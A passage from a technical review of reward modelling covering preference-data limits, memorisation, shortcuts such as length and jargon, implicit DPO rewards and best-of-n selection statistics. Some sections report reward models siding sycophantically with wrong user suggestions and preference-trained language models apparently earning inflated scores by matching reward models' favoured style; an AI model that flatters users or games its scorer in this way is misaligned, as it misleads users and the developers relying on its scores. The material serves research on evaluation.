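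Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when people have different tastes, the model can only move scores closer together. A 60–40 vote gives a margin of 0.41 whether everyone finds the responses nearly equal or 60% love one and 40% love the other. Giving each response a variance as well as an average score doesn't solve the problem, because votes on pairs don't determine both. For instance, doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

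A single score can also fail when everyone wants the same thing but some differences are harder to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this case. The target is the ranking people would give after considering everything relevant. For each pair, Xing models the log-odds of the vote (the logarithm of one response's chance of winning divided by the other's) as

log-odds = η + β × (difference in considered quality)

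Here β measures how much attention people give the difference, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for a familiar format. A vote near 50–50 may mean that two responses are equally good, or that β is tiny and people are missing an important difference, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer.

Xing gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can reproduce the votes. The log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of responses, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. If β is the same for all pairs and there is no bias, the votes pass the test and the fitted ranking is right. The votes generally fail if β varies between pairs.

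Suppose responses A, B and C have considered qualities of 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, while A's advantages over both are hard to see. With one of the settings Xing considers, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The better response wins most of the comparisons in every pair, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores with the lowest loss are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because, with equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted order follows the Borda score, which is a response's average win rate. That is 64% for B (the average of 40% and 88%) and 60% for A.

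When the log-odds are close to zero, this reversal happens whenever the log-odds of B over C are greater than the log-odds of A over C plus twice the log-odds of A over B. The fitted scores also depend on how often annotators see each pair, so the ranking partly depends on how the developers collected the data.

Votes can also pass the loop test and still produce a wrong ranking. Suppose β is 0.2 everywhere and a well-formatted response gets a bonus of 0.5 regardless of quality. A plain response that is better by 1 gains only 0.2 for its quality, so it scores 0.3 points below the well-formatted one. Scores fit these votes perfectly, so the loss does not reveal the error.

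Xing tested whether a single score per model could represent votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2% of the total, against the 2.5% expected from sampling error (p = 0.008). This suggests that a single score isn't quite enough, but using one loses only an estimated 0.0013 bits of information per comparison after allowing for sampling error. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern without any limits on attention. The test also ranks whole language models rather than responses to one prompt, where hidden differences might matter more. The defect it shows in the Bradley–Terry model is far too small to explain near-chance ranking.

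### Many pairs can carry little information

A preference dataset can contain much less information than its number of pairs suggests. Ranking nine responses to one prompt produces 36 pairs, but nine scores have only eight independent differences, and every pair shares the same topic and probably the same annotator. OpenAI's 2022 reward model was trained on batches of up to 2,304 comparisons from only 64 prompts. Lambert explains that mixing such comparisons into the dataset as unrelated examples causes overfitting, so developers usually keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses.

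A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If each prompt contributes m pairs whose errors have a correlation of c, then n pairs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent pairs. With 36 pairs per prompt, the 2,304 comparisons are equivalent to about 510 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 125 if it is 0.5.

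If one annotator who likes bullet points labels 5,000 pairs, the labels reflect only one person's view of bullet points, but the usual loss treats them as independent evidence that bullet points are good.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), researchers trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with 5 to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparing responses to different prompts also helped, most of all when the responses to each prompt were very similar. A larger reward model supplied the labels in that study, and people may find comparisons across prompts harder.

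The choice of dataset can matter as much as its size. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on Reddit data, and 74 to 75% after training on either of two safety datasets. The safety datasets produced larger margins than the Reddit data but covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test.

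### What more data can fix

More data removes the effect of random label errors. Zhu and colleagues restate the classical result that the fitted scores converge to the true ones if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and annotators keep comparing every pair. In their three-option example, a few hundred more comparisons with the third option would solve the problem, but another thousand between the first two would not help.

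Even when more data helps, a reward model can improve slowly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 70% to 75% would take more than 20 times as much data. Differences between responses that labelers tend to overlook require even more. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with 1/β², where β is how much attention labelers give the difference. A difference that gets a tenth of the attention needs about a hundred times as many labels, and one that gets no attention can't be learned from labels at all.

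Adding more comparisons does not correct a reward model that has the wrong form. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no set of scores could represent and increased the training data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that did fit the model, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. Annotators' systematic errors also persist, because new labels from the same people repeat them.

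Collecting more ratings of each response reduces the noise in a held-out set. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.30 is measured as 0.15, and adding more responses with one rating each only narrows the confidence interval around 0.15.

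## What do reward models learn in place of quality?

Suppose the longer response is preferred in 60% of a dataset's pairs. A reward model that used only length could score the longer response in each pair 0.41 points higher, which would lower the Bradley–Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.673. To bring the loss close to zero, it also has to order the other 40% of pairs correctly. It can do that by learning what made the shorter responses better, or by memorising those pairs. If it memorises them, the training loss can be just as low, but the reward model will still rank new responses mostly by length.

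Length is a shortcut in this example, meaning a feature that correlates with good labels in the training data but doesn't make a response good. Researchers have also found reward models that rely on formatting, jargon, confident wording or the style of a particular language model.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues tested directly which preference pairs a reward model memorises. For each pair, they calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

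counterfactual memorisation = average probability of the annotator's choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, and their averages come from the 25 training runs described earlier. If a pair's average probability is 0.95 when it was in training and 0.40 when it was not, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.55, and the reward model orders it correctly only because it was trained on that pair. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has the same counterfactual memorisation, 0.05, as one with averages of 0.45 and 0.40, so the study analyses both averages as well as the difference.

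The study used two datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs from some 1,400 people in 38 countries. In the first turn of each conversation, a person rated up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. In later turns, the person compared two responses from the model that had won the first turn. The other dataset, which the study calls COMMUNITY, has 137,000 English-language pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses all written by the same language model.

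Each reward model started from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and was trained for three passes through the data. Held-out accuracy was highest after the first pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY by the end of training. Training loss, meanwhile, dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a sign that the reward model had memorised examples during the previous one.

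To find out what made a pair easy to learn or predict, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about users and language models, then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from the differences between the two responses. In PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variation in performance on training pairs and 52% on held-out pairs. In COMMUNITY, it explained 63% and 38%.

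The table shows how much each group of features influenced those predictions on average. Larger numbers mean more influence.

| Features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which language model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
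| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

### Easy pairs, dataset artefacts and length

The reward models memorised easy pairs more than hard ones. They fitted training pairs better when the person judging them had strongly preferred one response, but a strong preference helped much less on new pairs. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for the clear cases and memorise only the difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the loss encourages the opposite, because a model can safely reduce it by widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly.

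Some of this effect may come from the study's design. On PRISM, the training loss included a term for the gap between the person's two ratings, which gave the reward models direct information about preference strength. COMMUNITY has no such ratings, so the study estimated strength from how often different people chose the same response. When people disagree about a pair, no single set of scores can fit all their labels, so pairs with weak preferences are bound to look harder to memorise.

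The reward models also memorised incidental details of how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never saw the language models' names, but they could pick up each one's style. They did worse on pairs where a person preferred the response from a language model that usually scored low, and much worse if the pair was not in the training data.

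This shortcut is partly justified, because the reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as people did (Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85). But recognising a good language model's style helps little in best-of-n selection, where every response comes from the same policy. The reward models fitted PRISM pairs less well when both responses came from the same language model.

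In COMMUNITY, where one language model wrote everything, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But almost everyone in the group joined in a second recruitment wave, so the reward models may have memorised something peculiar to how that wave's data was collected.

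The reward models relied too heavily on length and compliance when ranking unseen pairs, where these features had at least twice as much influence as on training pairs. The models tended to order a pair correctly, whether or not they had seen it, if people preferred the longer or more complex response. They had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the shorter response or a refusal. A separate analysis, which looked for recurring features without a predefined list, found a similar pattern in PRISM. The preferred response was often brief, sometimes a single word, in the most heavily memorised pairs, but typically long, neutral and fully compliant in the pairs that the models got right either way. The analysis found no such clear divisions in COMMUNITY.

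These results are correlational. A feature can predict a reward model's performance because it correlates with something the study did not measure, and establishing the cause would require changing the reward model's internal state directly. The scores for individual pairs are also rough, because each pair was held out only five times. If a pair's probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.09. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable.

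The reward models were small, and the number of parameters trained was only about 2% of the full model's total, which earlier research suggests reduces memorisation. A smaller repeat of the experiment with three billion parameters led to the same conclusions, with slightly more memorisation. Training for three passes over the data probably increased memorisation and made it look more common than it is in practice, since developers often stop after one.

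### Biases in strong reward models

Larger and better reward models use shortcuts too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa. The Skywork models included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

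For the length test, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of school mathematics problems. It then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model ranks the correct solution above the incorrect one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions, but it usually ranked the correct solution first once it was padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long responses, ranked the incorrect solution first more often when the correct one was padded.

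Length mattered much less among responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The within-prompt correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in magnitude across the five reward models, and on mathematics problems it was 0.08. Across the pooled responses in RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for the leading Skywork model. At a within-prompt correlation of 0.10, length accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores, so it alone can't explain why a strong reward model ranks responses badly. Length would matter more for a reward model whose correlation with true quality was only 0.1 to 0.2.

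Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when stated plainly than when hedged. In multiple-choice questions, scores depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions.

The test for sycophancy used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly without help. The researchers then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model went along with it:

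| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since it agreed with nearly all of the correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. The model had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should not have lowered its accuracy to 60%. Its scores may be unstable when the prompt changes.

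Fein and colleagues also found signs that reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how typical each was of a given language model compared with nine others. The correlation between this measure and the reward was weak on average (0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value) but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. The test did not control for quality, so part of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality.

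*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward-model scores with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Five popular reward models scored many language models' responses to 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Language models with higher Arena ratings generally received higher scores, but some, such as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored above language models that people rated much more highly. The overrated language models had all been trained on preferences, which may have taught them the style that reward models favour.

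Zhu and colleagues measured this error by comparing Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini. They took the difference between the win rates implied by the reward model and by human votes, then divided it by the larger of the human-implied win and loss rates. The result ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. For example, if human votes implied a 40% win rate for Gemma, an error of 0.64 in Gemma's favour would mean the reward model implied 78%.

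### When length and style are part of quality

A reward model may be right to score longer responses higher. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) made this point after finding that GPT-4 almost always chose the longer of two creative answers when their lengths differed greatly. The longer answers might have been better, but the experiment had no independent measure of quality to check this. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability (including consistency and lack of toxicity), which does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. It is reasonable to prefer a longer response for its extra information but not for padding.

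People also tend to choose longer responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, human raters favoured them slightly more than language models did. A reward model that predicts people's choices accurately should therefore have some preference for length. That preference is desirable only if people had good reasons for choosing the longer response, and they may have been impressed by detail they did not check.

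Researchers can separate a reward model's errors from preferences it shares with people by changing one feature of a response and comparing the model's scores with human judgments of the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The study compared their majority vote with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork data.

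The results differed greatly by feature. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but their rankings differed from the human majority's in only about 15%, so people mostly preferred lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the rankings differed more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. With only 100 pairs per feature, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap for vagueness and jargon is too large to dismiss as a matter of taste.

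Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one response in a pair contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models therefore preferred jargon much more strongly than the annotators had. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found signs of related shortcuts in RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language, though it examined only 50 pairs.

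The right length and style also depend on the request. Under the annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can receive different ratings. For instance, a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question is succinct.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can make that kind of judgement. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote prompts that each called for one of the four styles. For example, a formal, very short definition of armed robbery was the right response to a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suited a safety workshop for teenagers.

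The best of 24 reward models ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model that always favoured the same style would do no better than chance on this test, however popular that style was in its training data. Reward models can therefore adapt to a requested style, but not reliably. Language models decided which response suited which prompt, and the researchers checked only 20% of the tasks by hand, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the test.

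### New language models and new domains

Shortcuts become less useful when the responses change. A rule such as "choose the response with a list" can't rank a batch in which every response has one, and it can favor the worst answers if a new language model uses lists for those. Smaller changes can also lower accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones.

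Reward models can lose much more accuracy when the subject changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* trained standard reward models on pairs of mathematics solutions, starting from six language models with between one and eight billion parameters. The reward models correctly ordered 97% of held-out pairs from the same dataset and 99% from another mathematics dataset. On chat and code, their accuracy was 50.5%, almost exactly chance, so whatever they had learned to recognize in mathematics solutions did not indicate quality there.

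Training a reward model on responses from more language models can help it judge responses from new ones. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scorer to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed, and measured it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For agents built on a language model absent from training, the average AUROC was 0.795 after training on attempts by one other model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for a model included in training. The tasks stayed the same, so the improvement came from the variety of models. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, however, the trained scorer did no better than an untrained version, and sometimes did worse, regardless of how much data it had trained on.

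### Reward models implied by a trained policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. This recovers the reward from the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Any policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. This score leaves out a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. An explicit reward model has a separate output for the score.

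The first systematic comparison found that implicit reward models transferred less well than explicit ones. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from three language models. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, it was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings that differed from training, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. They also did worse in separate tests with new prompts and with responses from a new language model.

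Later results are more mixed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compared the two kinds on several types of unseen data:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
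| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did badly when the wording changed but the task stayed similar. But after chat training, they were almost ten points better on mathematics and code. The study does not establish why.

Their explanation for the weakness is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words in a response. Let h be the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. If training changes only the explicit reward model's output layer, one small step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

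h(new) · ( h(better) − h(worse) )

When training raises the score of the better response, it usually also raises the score of a new response with much the same meaning, because the two have similar representations. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens (words or parts of words), so training can lower the score of a paraphrase of the better response.

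In a small experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to score statements of agreement above statements of disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

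Another proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. An experiment tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, yet could not produce any correct routes.

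The weakness also appears in newer tests of style. Zhou and Li compared two versions of the same language model. The explicit reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the implicit one 55.4%. When choosing among four responses, the explicit model picked the right one 39% of the time and the implicit one 31%.

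## What does a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 achieve when outputs are selected?

In best-of-n selection, a reward model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.15 gives about 15% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would. This estimate uses the same bivariate normal model as the earlier conversion from correlations to accuracies. Real scorers often come close to this estimate, but some fall far below it, for instance when many responses get the same score or the highest scores go to bad responses.

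### The gain from best-of-n

Consider all the responses a policy might write to one prompt. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of their true quality, r the correlation between score and quality, and z a response's score, measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. If scores and quality are jointly normal, then

quality = prompt average + r · σ_q · z + error

where the error averages zero at every value of z. Best-of-n picks the response with the largest z. Let M(n) be the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The error of the chosen response still averages zero, because the choice depends only on the scores. The average improvement over a random response is therefore

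gain = r · σ_q · M(n)

A perfect scorer has r = 1 and gains σ_q · M(n). Recovery is the share of that gain that a given scorer achieves, so in this model recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any n. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) derives the same result. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) credits a 1949 paper by Brogden on hiring tests with showing that the gain is proportional to the correlation.

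The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Within-prompt correlation | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 |

At a correlation of 0.15, best-of-16 selection improves quality by about 0.26 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. The average pick is as good as a response at the 60th percentile, while a perfect scorer's average pick would be at the 96th. The pick would be better than one new random response about 57% of the time. If the quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale (σ_q = 0.5), selection adds 0.13 points, compared with 0.88 for a perfect scorer.

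The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that M(n) never exceeds √(2 log n), which grows very little once n is large. Going from 16 samples to 256 multiplies the gain by only 1.6, while doubling the correlation doubles the gain at any n. To match a perfect choice between two responses, a reward model needs about 250 samples at a correlation of 0.2, about 7,000 at 0.15, and tens of millions at 0.1.

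### What the normal model assumes

The formula for the gain assumes that average quality rises linearly with the score, even among the highest scores, and that the scores are normally distributed with no ties. Recovery equals the correlation only if quality is also normally distributed, because the distribution of quality determines how much a perfect scorer could gain.

Output quality often isn't normally distributed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a gold reward model scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and the scores departed from a normal curve, particularly in the tails. A figure like "7,000 samples" depends on the tails, so it is only a rough guide.

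An exact formula needs none of these assumptions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the chosen response as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Here u is the rank of a response's score among all possible responses to the prompt, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and Q(u) is the average quality of responses at that rank. The result depends only on the order of the scores. As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards the highest-scoring responses. With n = 64, nearly half of the picks come from the top 1%. A correlation averages over the whole range, so two reward models with the same correlation can give very different results at n = 64.

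Because only the order matters, a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves. (The same paper shows that this is not always true when the scores are used for training.) An imperfect reward model's results depend on what its errors look like. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit:

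- If the errors are normal, the chosen response keeps getting better as n grows.
- If large errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), the improvement levels off below the maximum.
- If very large errors are more common still (a heavy-tailed distribution), an extremely high score says almost nothing about quality, and the result eventually falls back to that of random choice.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random choice if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. The highest scores then go mostly to bad responses that happened to get a large positive error. In one simulation with such errors, results declined at large n even though the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.83.

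Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice, at least for moderate n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on the five PPE correctness tests, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and test, the top-scoring eighth of responses was better than average. All six exceptions were on a coding test. For one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. For three others, selection made the results worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points. One of those three was Nemotron-340B, among the largest models tested, so using a large reward model does not guarantee that selection will help.

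Developers can check for this by plotting the quality of the selected responses against n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, plots this curve for up to 32 responses alongside the quality of the best available response at each n. The gap between the two curves shows how much a better scorer could add. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested, because a problem in the top 0.1% of scores is almost undetectable until n is in the hundreds.

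### Why a correlation pooled over prompts can mislead

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one.

| Prompt | Quality | Score | Quality minus prompt average | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| Easy | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 7 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Hard | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 2 | 4 | −1 | +1 |

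Across all six responses, the correlation between score and quality is 0.81, because both are higher on the easy prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average changes the correlation to −1. Best-of-3 would pick the worst response to each prompt.

When every prompt has the same number of responses, a pooled correlation splits exactly into these two parts:

pooled correlation = r_between · √(B_s · B_q) + r_within · √((1 − B_s)(1 − B_q))

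B_s is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between prompt averages, and B_q is the same share for quality. The correlation between prompt averages is r_between, and the correlation within prompts is r_within. If most of the variation lies between prompts, the second term is small and the pooled correlation is a poor guide to best-of-n results.

Viola tested which statistic best predicts how much quality a reward model's choices lose compared with perfect choices. On the PPE correctness tests, ranking the reward models by their average within-prompt correlation agreed well with ranking them by that loss (Kendall's tau of 0.82). Within-prompt pairwise accuracy did slightly better (0.86), and the pooled correlation did worse (0.64).

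Viola also calculates that, with 16 responses per prompt, any pooled correlation below about 0.90 is compatible with choosing the worst response to every prompt. A correlation of 0.15 therefore guarantees nothing. But this worst case allows for every scorer that could have that correlation, including many that nobody would build, so the normal model is a better guide to what usually happens.

### Landesberg's study of 5,000 prompts

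The most detailed measurements of recovery come from Landesberg, who used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, all written by Llama models. Two responses came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. It was prompted to act as a judge, not trained as a reward model, but its scores are used for selection in the same way. The measure of true quality was a number between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

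The pooled correlation between GPT-5's scores and quality was 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30), and recovery was 21.0% (18.9 to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in quality. With these figures, the formula above shows that the within-prompt part contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5's scores had been unrelated to quality within each prompt, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41. A perfect within-prompt correlation would have raised it only to about 0.63.

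Including obviously bad responses inflates the results further. The data also included a fifth response to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding these responses raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. Among pairs that it scored differently, GPT-5 ordered 98% correctly when one response was deliberately unhelpful and 68% when neither was.

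Rescaling the scores doesn't help if it preserves their order, because it can't change which response comes first. Landesberg rescaled five judges' scores in this way to match the quality labels more closely. The pooled correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery stayed almost the same.

### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. On about 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the highest score. Selection therefore nearly always ended in a random choice among the tied responses, and almost all of the gain came from ruling out lower-scoring ones.

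GPT-5 had more ties because it gave similar responses the same few scores. Having only 20 possible scores was not the main problem. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, and even five levels left it at 40.8%.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each one separately, cut the tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made both recovery figures higher than they would be on similar responses alone. But direct comparison also helped on harder pairs. GPT-5 had given tied scores to 3,662 pairs whose quality labels differed. When it compared the responses in those pairs directly, it almost always chose a side, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

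The results for choosing among four responses conflict. Combining the available pairwise judgements raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but hardly any of those prompts had judgements for all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons, separate scores did better:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
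| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These tests were small, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% here using separate scores, compared with 21.0% in the main study, so recovery depends heavily on the prompts and quality labels. Pairwise judging is worth trying when ties are common, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably improves best-of-4 selection.

### How well does the normal model predict recovery?

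Landesberg repeated the main test with five judges on 500 of the prompts. If the normal model were exact, the last two columns would match.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

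The largest difference is six percentage points, in the main study, where the model predicted 27% and the result was 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mostly to ties. The prediction also holds on 512 mathematics prompts from PPE, where answers are either right or wrong and quality is therefore far from normally distributed. The within-prompt correlation on those prompts was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

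But the model can fail badly. In a pilot with four fresh responses per prompt from a single policy, as is usual in best-of-n, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be much higher. In another test, GPT-4.1-nano also had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%. Both tests used GPT-5.2's judgements as the measure of quality.

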